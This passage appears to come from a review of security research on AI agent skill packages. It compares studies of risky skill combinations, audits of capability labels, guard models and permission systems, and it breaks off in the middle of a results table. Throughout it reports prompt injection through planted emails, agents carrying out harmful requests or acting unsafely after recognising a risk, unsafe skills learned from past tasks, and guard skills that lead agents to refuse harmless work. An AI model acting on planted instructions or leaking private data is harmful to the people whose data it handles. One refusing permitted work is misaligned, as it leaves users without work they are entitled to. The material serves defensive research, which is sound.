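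A program searched each skill's instructions and code for text patterns associated with eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, receiving data, reading environment variables (settings that programs inherit, sometimes including passwords), starting programs, using credentials and collecting system information. A single match in either place was enough to label a skill with that capability. For example, a web address in the code or the phrase "call an API" in the instructions labeled a skill as able to send data. By this test, 70.5% of the skills could send data and 45.6% could read files.

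Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched at least one of the ten forbidden combinations by themselves. The other 651 passed, and Wang and colleagues paired each of them with every other:

*651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs*

In 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%), the combined capabilities matched a forbidden combination. The most common was reading files and sending data over the network, as with the expenses skill and the posting skill. It appeared in 71.6% of the flagged pairs.

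A skill that could both read files and send data would have failed the individual check, so each such pair combines one skill that can read files with one that can send data. The published counts for the ten combinations are consistent only if 159 of the 651 skills could read files and 212 could send data, which gives 159 × 212 = 33,708 pairs. The flagged rate therefore depends on how many skills have each label. SkillReact doesn't examine whether anything would pass from one skill to the other.

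The 651 skills are also an unusually limited group. According to the patterns, about 1,070 of the original 1,520 skills could send data, and roughly 860 of those failed the individual check. A registry that enforced this rule would have to reject 57% of its skills, so it seems unlikely that one would. Most users probably have at least one skill installed that SkillReact would flag by itself, and the 22.25% excludes pairs that include such a skill.

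### Checking a sample of the flags

To find out how many flags pointed to a real risk, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 cases, 20 for each combination. Each case was a flagged pair and one combination it matched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 rated every case separately, and a human auditor then made the final decision. A case counted as valid if both skills really had the flagged capabilities and the harm was plausible, even without evidence that an agent would cause it.

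| Capabilities in the forbidden combination | Flagged pairs | Valid cases out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read files, send data | 33,708 | 2 |
| Read environment variables, send data | 17,808 | 5 |
| Use credentials, send data | 13,568 | 5 |
| Use credentials, read files, send data | 6,996 | 5 |
| Collect system information, send data | 2,968 | 3 |
| Read environment variables, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
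| Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Send data, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Use credentials, send data, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Receive data, start programs | 56 | 1 |

The middle column adds up to 78,878, more than the number of flagged pairs, because one pair can match several combinations. For instance, every pair in the fourth row also appears in the first and third.

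The auditor judged 39 of the 200 cases valid, or 19.5%. But the sample gave all ten combinations equal space, although the first accounts for 42.7% of all matches and the last for less than 0.1%. Weighting each combination by its share of the matches gives

*V = Σ wₖ × (validₖ / 20) = 18.2%*

where *wₖ* is the share of combination *k* and *validₖ* is its number of valid cases. The 95% interval runs from 11.3% to 27.4%.

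The estimate depends heavily on the first row. If the auditor had accepted three cases there instead of two, the estimate would have risen by 2.1 percentage points, while one more valid case in the last row would have barely changed it. A second sample that took most of its cases from the first few rows would narrow the interval considerably.

### From valid matches to risky pairs

Applying the 18.2% to all matches gives

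*0.182 × 78,878 ≈ 14,400 valid matches*

This is a number of matches, and one risky pair can account for several of them. To estimate the number of pairs, Wang and colleagues apply the same percentage to the flagged pairs:

*0.182 × 22.25% ≈ 4.05% of all pairs, or about 8,600*

This step assumes that the matches of any one pair are either all valid or all invalid, and that pairs with several matches are as likely to be valid as pairs with one. Suppose, for example, that there are ten flagged pairs, nine with one match each and one with three, and that three of the 12 matches are valid. The same calculation would estimate that 25% of the ten pairs, or 2.5, are risky. But only one pair is risky if all three valid matches belong to the pair with three, and three pairs are risky if each valid match belongs to a different pair.

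The true share could therefore be above or below 4.05%. Each risky pair has at least one valid match, so there can't be more risky pairs than valid matches. With an estimated 14,400 valid matches, at most about 6.8% of all pairs are risky, though this limit depends on the estimate. To remove the assumption, the auditor would have had to judge each sampled pair against every combination it matched.

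If 4.05% of pairs are risky, ten skills picked at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs, of which 1.8 would be risky on average. Real users tend to install skills for related work, which could make risky pairs more or less common.

### How far to trust the labels and the auditor

Wang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the capabilities of 50 skills, and compared its labels with those from the text patterns. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.17 over the eight capabilities, which is weak agreement.

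The paper emphasizes that agreement was highest, at 0.50, for the network-sending label, which has the most influence on the flagged rate. This is only partly reassuring, because the largest group of flagged pairs also needs the file-reading label, for which agreement was 0.03. Since the second rater was a model, we can't tell from the low agreement which rater was wrong.

Other evidence suggests that the patterns label too many skills. A phrase such as "no API keys needed" can give a skill the credentials label, and 9.2% of all matched text was within 40 characters of a word like "no" or "not". In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) used language models to read the complete packages of 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, and found evidence of network sending in 31% and file reading in 35%. The samples differ, but 31% is less than half of SkillReact's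 70.5% for network sending.

The sample check corrects for false flags among the 47,075 pairs, but not for pairs that SkillReact missed. If the patterns failed to match a capability, the pair never reached the auditor. If a skill received two labels by mistake, it failed the individual check and was excluded before pairing. The true share of risky pairs in the registry could therefore in principle exceed 22.25%, which Wang and colleagues treat as an upper bound.

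The 18.2% depends on the judgement of a single auditor, one of the paper's authors, who saw both models' ratings before deciding. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 cases, and the auditor confirmed every one of those verdicts. This may be because the models are right whenever they agree, or because the auditor was reluctant to overrule them. The auditor judged 23 of the other 41 cases valid, more than half of all the valid cases in the sample. The models' ratings differed widely, with GPT-5.5 rating 52 of the 200 cases valid and Claude only 21. The 95% interval accounts for sampling error but not for these differences in judgement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend adding a second auditor and a round in which the auditor decides before seeing the ratings.

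### Counting connections instead of labels

Researchers find far fewer risky pairs when they require an actual connection between the two skills. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) examined 1,587 skills, about as many as SkillReact covered, from 75 popular GitHub repositories. Their scanner looks for files, settings, calls or returned values that link one skill to another, then traces whether untrusted or private content can reach a sensitive operation. It found two risky combinations, and the researchers demonstrated an attack on each. One combined a skill that retrieves past conversations with one that sends Slack messages.

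Li, Fu and colleagues applied both kinds of rule to the same skills, which makes for a cleaner comparison:

| Study | Skills compared | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 651 from ClawHub | Combined labels match a forbidden combination | 47,075 pairs |
| Li, Fu and colleagues, simple method | 1,062 from ClawHub | One skill's risk label matches another's | 829,462 links |
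| Li, Fu and colleagues, strict method | The same 1,062 | The agent can carry data from one skill to a forbidden operation in another | 13 chains |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 1,587 from GitHub | A traceable connection leads to a sensitive operation | 2 combinations |

Label matching can also make a registry look more connected than it is, because it links every skill with a given output label to every skill with the matching input label. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched the risk labels of 2,500 ClawHub skills and found that the high-risk ones formed a single connected network. They take this as a sign of systemic risk, but the method tends to produce such a network anyway.

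But the strict counts are probably too low. Li, Fu and colleagues tested a random 500 of the label-matched links by planting misleading text where an agent would read it. The links led to harm in 40.8% of trials with one agent, 7.0% with another and 1.6% with a third. Even 1.6% of 829,462 is about 13,000 links, compared with the 13 chains that passed the strict test. The number of risky pairs therefore depends heavily on the counting rule and the agent. SkillReact's 4.05% is best understood as an estimate of how many pairs a careful reader would find worrying.

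### Whether models act on risky pairs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would use such a pair to cause harm. They gave nine models an openly harmful request, to download a program and run it, along with three pairs of skills that together had the capabilities it required. The three Claude models ranged from issuing every command to refusing every time. Six models from other companies, which could only reply in text, varied almost as widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus complied fully in all nine of their trials and Qwen3.6-Flash in eight, but GLM-5.1 did so in three and Qwen3.7-Max in one.

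A model's response also depends on how the skills are presented. In other trials covering three kinds of harm, Sonnet 4.6 attempted a forbidden action in 10 of 27 trials when it saw only short descriptions of what two skills could do. When it saw the real text of published skills, it attempted none in 80 trials. The pair of skills alone is therefore not enough to predict whether an agent will misuse them.

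These trials had no condition without skills, but the control described earlier did, for the six models that answered in writing. Those models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 11 of 18 with the risky pair, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. Compliance was almost the same with either pair, so there is no evidence that the matching capabilities made the models more willing to comply.

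Two weaknesses in the control limit this conclusion. First, 17 of 18 trials already ended in compliance, so the test could hardly have detected an increase caused by skills. Second, the 18 trials were three runs on each of six models, and a model that refuses once will often refuse again. Two models changing their answers could therefore account for the whole drop from 17 to 11.

### Why SCR-Bench seems to show the opposite

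In SCR-Bench, harm was almost absent with one skill and reached 33.6% with two, whereas in SkillReact's control it was most common with none. Both results can be correct, because the tests differ in what they ask for and what they count:

| | SkillReact's control | SCR-Bench's neutral condition |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Names the harmful act openly | Describes an ordinary task |
| What the model can do without the skills | Agree to the request in writing | Neither find a target nor act on one |
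| What counts as harm | An answer that complies | A recorded change to a target that one skill found and another acted on |
| What it mainly measures | Willingness to carry out a harmful request | Whether the agent connects two skills into a harmful sequence |

If a user asks an agent to post a colleague's clinic bill to the whole team, the request itself is harmful, and the agent will either help or refuse regardless of which skills it has. SkillReact's control resembles this case. If the user instead asks for an expenses report and a team update, the request is harmless, and the team sees the bill only if the agent copies it from the expenses task into the update. SCR-Bench is closer to this second case, and a low score on it can mean that the model refused, failed to make the connection or lacked one of the two skills.

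SkillReact's control is weak evidence against SCR-Bench's main claim because the control included no innocent requests. But SCR-Bench doesn't show that a second skill makes a model more willing to do harm, because its scoring rule requires both skills.

Neither test shows what skills add to an agent that already has powerful tools. According to OpenClaw's *Tools and Plugins*, the agent that ClawHub serves has built-in tools for running shell commands, reading and writing files, using the web and sending messages, all allowed by default. OpenClaw recommends a skill for an agent that "already has the tools it needs" but lacks a workflow. Pandey and colleagues write that installing a skill "grants no privilege the session did not already hold".

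If SkillReact's rule also covered the agent's own tools, it would flag a default OpenClaw agent before the user had installed any skills. Every pair of skills would then count as risky, including two for writing poems. But if the owner removes the shell, web and messaging tools, a posting skill made only of instructions can't send anything. So in OpenClaw, the 22.25% figure mostly reflects what skills instruct an agent to do with access it already has. It would reflect new access only if the skills included their own tools or passwords.

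That guidance may still matter. In one case, Li, Fu and colleagues planted an email asking an agent to send confidential contract details to an attacker, and the agent did so using an installed skill for sending email. The agent refused when they repeated the test without that skill. The skill may have created the risk, but the email told the agent to use that skill by name, so removing it also made the instruction impossible to follow as written. A better test would have given the agent another way to send email and changed the planted email to match.

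### An experiment that would separate the explanations

When an agent with two skills causes harm, the skills may have given it new access, their text may have guided it towards a harmful sequence of actions, or the model may have done the same thing without them. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying the agent's tools, its skills and the user's request independently.

In the running example, the researchers would put an invented clinic bill among the receipts and connect the agent to a simulated team chat. One version of the agent would have tools for reading files and posting messages from the start, and another would get each tool only with the matching skill. The researchers would test each version with no skills, with only the expenses skill, with only the posting skill, with both, and with two unrelated skills of the same length. Half the requests would ask for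 an ordinary report and team update, and half would openly ask the agent to post the bill. Every request would state where the receipts are, so that no agent failed because it couldn't find them. In every test, the researchers would measure harm by whether private details from the bill appeared in the chat.

If the skills matter only because they add access, installing both should increase harm only in the agent that receives its tools with them. If their text guides the agent, installing both should also increase harm in the agent that had every tool from the start, and by more than installing the unrelated skills does. Comparing the pair with each skill alone in that agent would show whether the combination matters or whether one skill causes most of the increase. If harm depends only on the model's willingness, the results for that agent should differ between models and requests but hardly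 at all between sets of skills.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues ran part of this experiment in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026). They kept the harmful requests, models and tools the same and changed only the text in the prompt. The unsafe action rate was 53.4% with skills matched to the request, 43.4% with random skills and 39.1% with neutral text of the same length. This result points in the opposite direction from SkillReact's control and suggests that relevant instructions can increase harm without adding access. But every request was harmful, and the comparison didn't test two skills together against each one alone, so it doesn't show the effect of combining skills.

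The full experiment would also need many more trials than SkillReact's control, which had 18. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 30% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 290 independent trials in each condition.

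## When a useful skill meets a harmful request

Suppose an agent has only the posting skill, and a user pastes in a colleague's clinic bill and asks the agent to post it to the whole team. This one skill is enough to cause harm. The reviewer was right to approve it, because the package contains nothing harmful and does what its description promises. The danger comes from the user's request, which did not exist when the reviewer read the package.

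In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish malicious skills, whose authors attack the person who installs them, from harmful skills, which a user installs to attack someone else. A careful reviewer could reject either kind after reading it. The posting skill is neither, so the reviewer has to approve it. Does having the skill make the agent more likely to post the bill?

### Five models with and without skills

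Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, using pairs of related requests, one harmless and one harmful. They drew 101 pairs from AgentHarm, which covers online misuse such as fraud and harassment, 65 from LPS-Bench, which covers long computer tasks, and 150 from SafeAgentBench, a simulated household. Five models attempted every request with and without skills, while the tools, permissions, system prompt and starting conditions stayed the same.

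The skills came from successful runs on other, harmless tasks. Software cut these runs into sequences of two to five actions, and GPT-5.4-nano rewrote each sequence as a general procedure with placeholders for the details. For each new request, an embedding search added the three closest skills to the prompt. The search didn't check whether a request was allowed, so a harmful request retrieved the harmless procedures that matched it best.

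These are the averages over the five models:

| | Harmless tasks completed | Unsafe action rate | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 64.1% → 71.5% | 55.2% → 70.9% | 32.6% → 44.7% |
| AgentHarm | 64.6% → 75.4% | 24.7% → 30.9% | 10.3% → 12.7% |
| LPS-Bench | 32.3% → 45.0% | 49.5% → 58.5% | 33.0% → 37.0% |
| Average | 53.7% → 64.0% | 43.1% → 53.4% | 25.3% → 31.4% |

Skills raised both the success rate on harmless tasks and the unsafe action rate by 10.3 percentage points. The match is a coincidence, since the two rates measure different things on different requests. Completed harm rose by 6.1 points. The unsafe action rate rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though in one case by only 1.2 points.

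Skills that experts wrote without using any agent's past runs had much the same effect. They raised success on harmless tasks by 8.7 points and the unsafe action rate by 12.7 points. So the problem doesn't seem to come from a flaw that agents introduce when they write their own skills.

SkillReact's control had the opposite result, perhaps because its models could only reply in writing. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same AgentHarm requests in conversation and with tools. The models refused between 72.5% and 99.8% of the requests in conversation, but between 9.6% and 79.4% when they had tools and were instructed to use them. A model's written replies are therefore a poor guide to what it will do as an agent.

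### Runs that changed

Zhang and colleagues also compared runs on the same harmful request with and without skills. With skills, 50 of the 151 runs that had been safe became unsafe, and 11 of the 165 that had been unsafe became safe. These counts match the rates for Qwen3-30B on all three benchmarks, so they describe only that model, not all five.

A third of the safe runs, 50 in all, became unsafe with skills, but that count overstates the effect. Models vary from run to run, so some of those 50 would probably have been unsafe on a second attempt even without skills. The net change is a better measure. With skills, 39 more of the 316 runs were unsafe, raising the rate from 52.2% to 64.6%.

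Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole change. If skills made no difference, flips in the two directions should be about equally common, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 11 would occur less than once in a million times. The evidence from AgentHarm alone is much weaker, because a split at least as uneven as its 14 to 6 would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent broke a safety rule but didn't complete the harmful task. For example, an agent might copy the clinic bill into a shared folder and then fail to send the message. A test that counted only completed harmful tasks would record that run as safe, even though colleagues could already open the bill.

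### Which part of a skill matters

Matched skills led to more unsafe actions than random skills or neutral text of the same length. With no added text, the average unsafe action rate was 43.1%. Matched skills raised it by 10.3 points and random skills by only 0.3. Neutral text lowered it by 4 points, so it seems to have made the agents slightly safer. The 14.3-point gap between matched skills and neutral text therefore overstates how much matched skills raise the rate.

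Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the matched skills. In one version they deleted the numbered steps and kept the title, purpose and conditions of use. In another they kept only the steps. They also replaced each skill with the record of the run it came from. The results again match Qwen3-30B, so they can stand beside that model's other scores:

| Text added to the prompt | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench | All 316 requests |
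|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 64.0% | 9.9% | 36.9% | 41.1% |
| Matched skills without their steps | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% | 49.4% |
| Random skills | 71.3% | 16.8% | 56.9% | 50.9% |
| Nothing | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Records of the original runs | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 53.8% |
| Steps only | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% | 62.0% |
| Full matched skills | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% | 64.6% |

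The matched skills added no harm overall without their steps, while the steps alone added most of the harm that the full skills did. A reviewer can't fix this by deleting the steps, because they are the procedure (*π*), the reason for installing a skill.

The records of past runs contained the same experience as the skills but had little effect. Something about turning a record into reusable instructions seems to matter. The rewriting changed the wording, structure and length at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible.

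It is also unclear whether skills make agents more willing to do harm or just better at it. The unsafe action rate counts only actions that the agent carried out. If an agent tries to post the bill but gets an argument wrong, the run counts as safe. A skill that lists the right arguments would make that run unsafe, even if the agent were no more willing to do harm. In one of the paper's examples, though, the agent does seem more willing with skills. When asked to microwave a phone, it refused without skills because of the danger, but with skills it recognised the danger and switched the microwave on anyway.

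An earlier study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough idea of how much competence contributes. The researchers gave agents notes from past harmless tasks, and this also increased harm. They read the cases that had changed from safe to unsafe. In the household test, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened mainly because the notes had fixed the format of the agent's output. In the web test, the share was at most 17%. In most of the other cases, the notes had supplied a routine for carrying out a task, which could increase either willingness or skill.

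Whether the agent became more willing or more capable matters little to the colleague whose bill is now in the chat, but it affects the remedy. Training a model to refuse more firmly would help with willingness. If the agent was always willing to carry out such requests and has only now become able to, its earlier safety record was partly luck.

### Refinement on harmless tasks

Improving a skill may not make it safer. Zhang and colleagues let each of the five models refine its skills over 100 rounds on AgentHarm and SafeAgentBench, using only harmless tasks. After each round, an editing model proposed a revision. The system accepted it only if the average score on harmless test tasks rose by at least 0.01 and the agent completed at least as many of them in full.

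Success on harmless tasks rose by an average of 9.6 points between the initial and final skills. The unsafe action rate rose by 4.9 points and completed harm by 5.4. All ten final sets of skills had a higher unsafe action rate than the initial sets. The acceptance test could not prevent this because it never measured what the revised skills did with a harmful request.

Skills can become more unsafe when agents learn from harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents learn skills from alternating blocks of malicious and harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm carried over into a new session with only harmless requests. In one example, a user asks for an automatic step that uploads private settings from a project, and the agent saves that step as the standard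 procedure. Someone who later asks for the standard set-up gets the upload too. A reviewer who reread this skill could catch the problem because the skill itself is unsafe, but a skill refined only on harmless tasks may contain nothing for a reviewer to find.

Another option is to let agents store their refusals. When Zhao and colleagues did this, harm rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had become too ready to refuse.

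### Checking each tool call

If a skill's text can't reveal the danger, a check has to look at the request as well. Zhang and colleagues tested a guard that does this before every tool call. A separate language model receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, and the proposed call with all its arguments, but not the skills or the agent's reasoning. It then allows or blocks the call. Blocking a call also ends the agent's work on the task. If the guard crashes or takes too long, the call is blocked.

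The design follows *ToolSafe* (2026), in which a guard model checks whether the request is harmful, whether the proposed call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call itself is safe.

The guard's results match Qwen3-30B too:

| | Unsafe: SafeAgentBench | Unsafe: AgentHarm | Unsafe: LPS-Bench | Harmless tasks completed, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% | 62.2%, 69.2%, 50.8% |
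| No skills, guard | 38.7% | 6.9% | 16.9% | 62.2%, 58.8%, 50.8% |
| Skills | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% | 70.3%, 79.0%, 60.0% |
| Skills, guard | 44.0% | 6.9% | 20.0% | 67.6%, 71.9%, 52.3% |

For agents with skills, the guard lowered the unsafe action rate by 23.8 to 46.2 points, but it also lowered success on harmless tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points. Agents with both skills and the guard still did better on harmless tasks than agents with neither, though on LPS-Bench the difference was 1.5 points, or one task out of 65.

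The guard removed most of the harm that skills added and much of the harm that occurred without them. Even with the guard, 44% of harmful requests on SafeAgentBench led to at least one unsafe action. On LPS-Bench, it cut completed harm from 55.4% to 3.1%, but 20% of runs still included an unsafe action, so it often intervened only after the first violation.

These figures may somewhat overstate how well the guard works. A language model also judged whether an action was unsafe when a fixed rule couldn't decide. If it missed some of the same harmful actions as the guard, the figures don't count those failures.

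The experiment also did not test harm that follows from a harmless request, such as the original request for an expenses report and a team update. The guard would receive the text of the update and could block an obvious leak. But if the agent had opened forty receipts one at a time, the clinic bill could be more than 20 steps back, and the guard would receive a line such as "Sam was at the clinic again on Tuesday" without the document that shows it is private.

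### How far the result extends

Four of the five models have between 20 and 30 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-5.4-nano, is the smallest of its family. Today's leading models are far stronger and might be better at refusing harmful requests whatever skills they have. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that size alone doesn't remove the effect. Notes from harmless tasks raised the rate of harm for all seven models they tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 23% on one web benchmark and from 30.1% to 39.0% in the household test. In a second version of the web test, notes raised its rate to 22%, while extra instructions of the same length left it at 17%. But those models are now old, and the notes were not SKILL.md packages.

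Zhang and colleagues also put the full text of the skills in their experiments' prompts from the start, whereas a coding agent normally sees only descriptions and has to decide to open a skill. With that normal setup, an agent that refuses a harmful request immediately would never read the steps that seem to cause the damage.

Each agent received three skills at once, but the study didn't isolate the effect of combining them. The two risks could add up in practice, because a larger library is more likely to contain a good match for any request, including a harmful one.

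### Skills whose safety depends on the situation

Some skills are safe for some users and dangerous for others, which puts them between the harmless posting skill and a plainly malicious one. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a local guide based on a company's internal documents, and the writing skill sends the text to an outside service for processing. This is ordinary work if the company has approved that service, but otherwise the agent has leaked the documents. The package is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who doesn't know what the company has approved can't tell whether the skill is safe.

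OpenSkillRisk contains 263 risky skills from two public marketplaces. Of these, 139 are malicious and 124 depend on context, meaning they would be acceptable with clear and limited permission from the user. Each skill comes with a harmless request that the agent could complete safely. The agent works in a sandbox that records unsafe actions without letting them do damage. The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and agent software, and told every agent that skills might contain risks the user didn't know about.

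On average, agents acted unsafely with 22.0% of the malicious skills and 35.6% of the context-dependent ones. They warned the user about 62.9% and 51.4% respectively. The averages conceal a large difference between models:

| Model and agent | Unsafe with malicious skills | Unsafe with context-dependent skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 3.6% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 7.2% | 28.2% |
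| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 8.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 13.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 31.7% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini CLI | 69.8% | 33.9% |

Rates for malicious skills range from under 4% to almost 70%, while rates for context-dependent skills fall between 25.8% and 50.0% in all 15 combinations. The better models had apparently learned to recognize obviously malicious skills, but this helped them much less when the danger came from a lack of permission.

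The comparison between the two groups is flawed, though, because each group had its own tasks, and those for the context-dependent skills were more complex. As a check, Liu and colleagues ran three of the models without the skills. On average, these models acted unsafely in 4.6% of the tasks for malicious skills and 15.6% of those for context-dependent skills, compared with 28.5% and 41.1% when they had the skills. Most of the gap between the groups therefore existed without the skills. Adding the skills raised the unsafe rate by about 25 percentage points in both groups, which is strong evidence that agents follow risky instructions, but not that context-dependent skills add more risk than malicious ones.

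Recognising a risk didn't always stop an agent from acting unsafely. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a warning in 72.6% of all tasks, but in 8.0% it recognised the risk and either acted unsafely anyway or warned the user only afterwards.

Liu and colleagues also wrote a guard skill with guidance on recognising risky skills. When four models could choose whether to open it, their unsafe rates fell by only 0.8 to 4.2 points, perhaps because an agent that hasn't noticed a risk has little reason to seek advice about it. When the guard skill was always in the context, the rates fell by 11.0 to 21.3 points. But the agents then also blocked or refused 22.5% of tasks with harmless skills, and Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked or refused 60% of such tasks.

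An agent's settings are also part of the context. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) searched for settings that would lead an agent to misuse a skill and found them for 75.1% of 473 popular ClawHub skills. A separate judge rated 91.8% of the successful settings as harmless in themselves.

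## Checks that look at combinations of skills

In late January 2026, attackers began publishing skills on ClawHub that installed a password-stealing program. This campaign, known as ClawHavoc, shows why registries need to inspect skills one at a time. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) collects counts of the malicious skills. Koi Security, a security firm, found 341 among the 2,857 skills then listed, about one in eight, and 335 of them came from ClawHavoc. By mid-February, Koi's count had reached 824. Antiy CERT, another security team, counted 1,184 malicious packages in the registry's historical repository.

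Each of these skills was harmful by itself, so a registry could have caught it without knowing what else a user had installed. ClawHub scans the scripts and declared permissions of every submission. It labels a submission clean if it passes, flags it if it is suspicious, and rejects it if it is malicious.

### What a check on one skill can observe

A per-skill check can read everything in a package, including its instructions, commands, web addresses and code, but not the user's request, the files the skill will open or the agent's other skills.

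Bhardwaj's own scanner of this kind, SkillFortify, caught 250 of 270 malicious skills (92.6%) on a constructed benchmark and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. The harmless skills were designed to contain nothing suspicious. Real skills often run programs and use the network, so they would probably cause some false alarms. Eight of the 20 malicious skills SkillFortify missed had the same name as a company's private skill, so an agent might download the wrong one. It missed every skill of this kind because the danger comes from another skill having the same name, which nothing inside the package shows.

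Cisco warns in the documentation for its skill scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk". This applies even more to the expenses skill and the posting skill, because a perfect scanner would correctly find nothing wrong with either.

### SkillReact's check at installation

Wang and colleagues turned SkillReact's rule into a check that runs whenever a user installs a skill. Its input is a list of capability labels. Let *U* be the pooled capabilities of the skills already installed, *s* the new skill and *B* the set of ten forbidden combinations. The check looks for combinations that the new skill would complete:

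*V = {b ∈ B : b ⊆ U ∪ Cap(s) and b ⊄ U}*

If *V* is empty, the check allows the installation. It blocks the skill if *V* contains a combination rated critical, such as one that involves credentials, and warns about any other combination. A second mode lists each pair responsible, with the text that led to each label, so a reviewer can judge whether the labels are right.

The result for the running example depends on which version of the expenses skill the user has:

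| Expenses skill | When the user installs it | When the user then adds the posting skill |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads receipts | Allowed | Warning: reading files and sending data |
| Also writes a report and runs `add_totals.py` | Warning: writing files and starting programs | Blocked: sending data, writing files and starting programs |

The warning in the first row is correct. The block in the second row addresses a different danger, that an agent might download, save and run a program. Neither skill does this, but together they have the capabilities it would require.

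The check takes less than a millisecond per installation on the full collection of 1,520 skills. Wang and colleagues did not test how users respond to its warnings or how much harm it prevents. Most warnings about reading files and sending data would probably be false alarms, since only 2 of the 20 such cases in their audit were real risks.

Users would also see these warnings early. Only 42.8% of the skills passed SkillReact's check by themselves, so the chance that five skills picked at random would all pass is 0.428⁵, or about 1.4%. Nearly every user with five skills would therefore have seen a warning or a block. Once a user accepts a warning, the combination is in the pool, and *V* leaves it out from then on. If the user later adds a skill that reads medical records, the check may allow it without a warning. The new connection would still appear in the list of pairs, but only someone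 who opened the list would see it.

Because the input contains only capabilities, the check can't detect misplaced trust. If a review skill tells the agent that a currency converter is safe, the check gives the same result for the converter whether the review is right or wrong. It might also block a payment skill for combining credentials with network access, but its input doesn't show whether a manager approved the bill.

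### KnotScryer and the path between skills

KnotScryer, a tool built by Li, Fu and colleagues, is the source of the strict count of 13 chains given earlier. It records much more about each skill than a set of labels. For the running example, its summary might contain the following:

| | Expenses skill | Posting skill |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A month | A destination and some text |
| Output | A report and the text of receipts, marked private | A confirmation |
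| Effect | Reads local files | Sends text over the network |
| Exposure | The agent sees the output | The text leaves the computer |

Each entry comes with the passage that supports it and a confidence score. KnotScryer connects skills by the handoff conditions described earlier, and it requires evidence that the agent can see one skill's output and supply the other's input. It then searches the connections for paths that break one of four policies:

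- private data reaches an unauthorised network send
- outside content reaches the agent's context or decides its next task
- code or commands reach something that will run them
- manipulative content reaches the agent's memory or settings

The search abandons a path if a step removes the sensitive content or requires explicit authorization. A program then replays each remaining path with a marker in place of the data to confirm that the marker reaches the end. Finally, a language model judges whether one plausible task would connect all the steps, and it can reject paths but not add them.

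The 612 paths mentioned earlier came from 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. In tests, an average of 79.2% of the paths led to harm. The other 20.8% are not all false alarms, since each path had only two attempts per agent and model. With any given model, at most 2.8% of the paths led to no harm in any of the three agents.

KnotScryer's detection rate is unknown because nobody has a complete list of dangerous paths to compare its results with, but one of the paper's own experiments suggests that it misses many. On 1,062 popular skills, it found 13 paths using the full set of conditions. When Li, Fu and colleagues dropped the condition that the agent can see the output, it found 126, of which 40.0%, or about 50, led to harm. The condition therefore removed most of the false alarms, but also dozens of real risks.

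Cisco's per-skill scanner rated every skill safe in 84 of the 612 paths (13.7%), so the paper is only partly right to present its paths as invisible to such scanners. In 522 others, the scanner rated at least one skill unsafe. A user who rejected every skill rated unsafe would have avoided those paths without analyzing combinations, but might also have rejected many useful skills and would not have learned from the warnings how two skills could combine.

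KnotScryer should flag the path from the expenses skill to the posting skill if its summary marks the receipts as private and the posting skill doesn't require authorization. An operator could then prevent both skills from being available at once. The tool does not cover skills that exchange data without going through the agent, such as a posting script that reads the reports folder directly. None of its four policies covers an agent that relies on a mistaken review or treats advice as approval. Someone could write such a policy, but the summary would still not show whether the review was correct.

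### Permissions while the agent works

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of permissions from Android. Each skill comes with a manifest that lists the capabilities it might use and specifies whether the runtime should allow each one, ask the user or refuse. The manifest can also set limits, such as restricting access to a particular folder. Before every tool call, the runtime identifies the capability the call needs and looks for a matching permission. If the call runs a script, a separate model first reads the script and lists the capabilities it needs.

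They tested this with 50 skills, each in two altered versions. One version blended a harmful instruction into the skill's normal steps, and the other stated it bluntly. These are the results over three agents:

| | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded, blended instruction | 35.3% | 20.7% |
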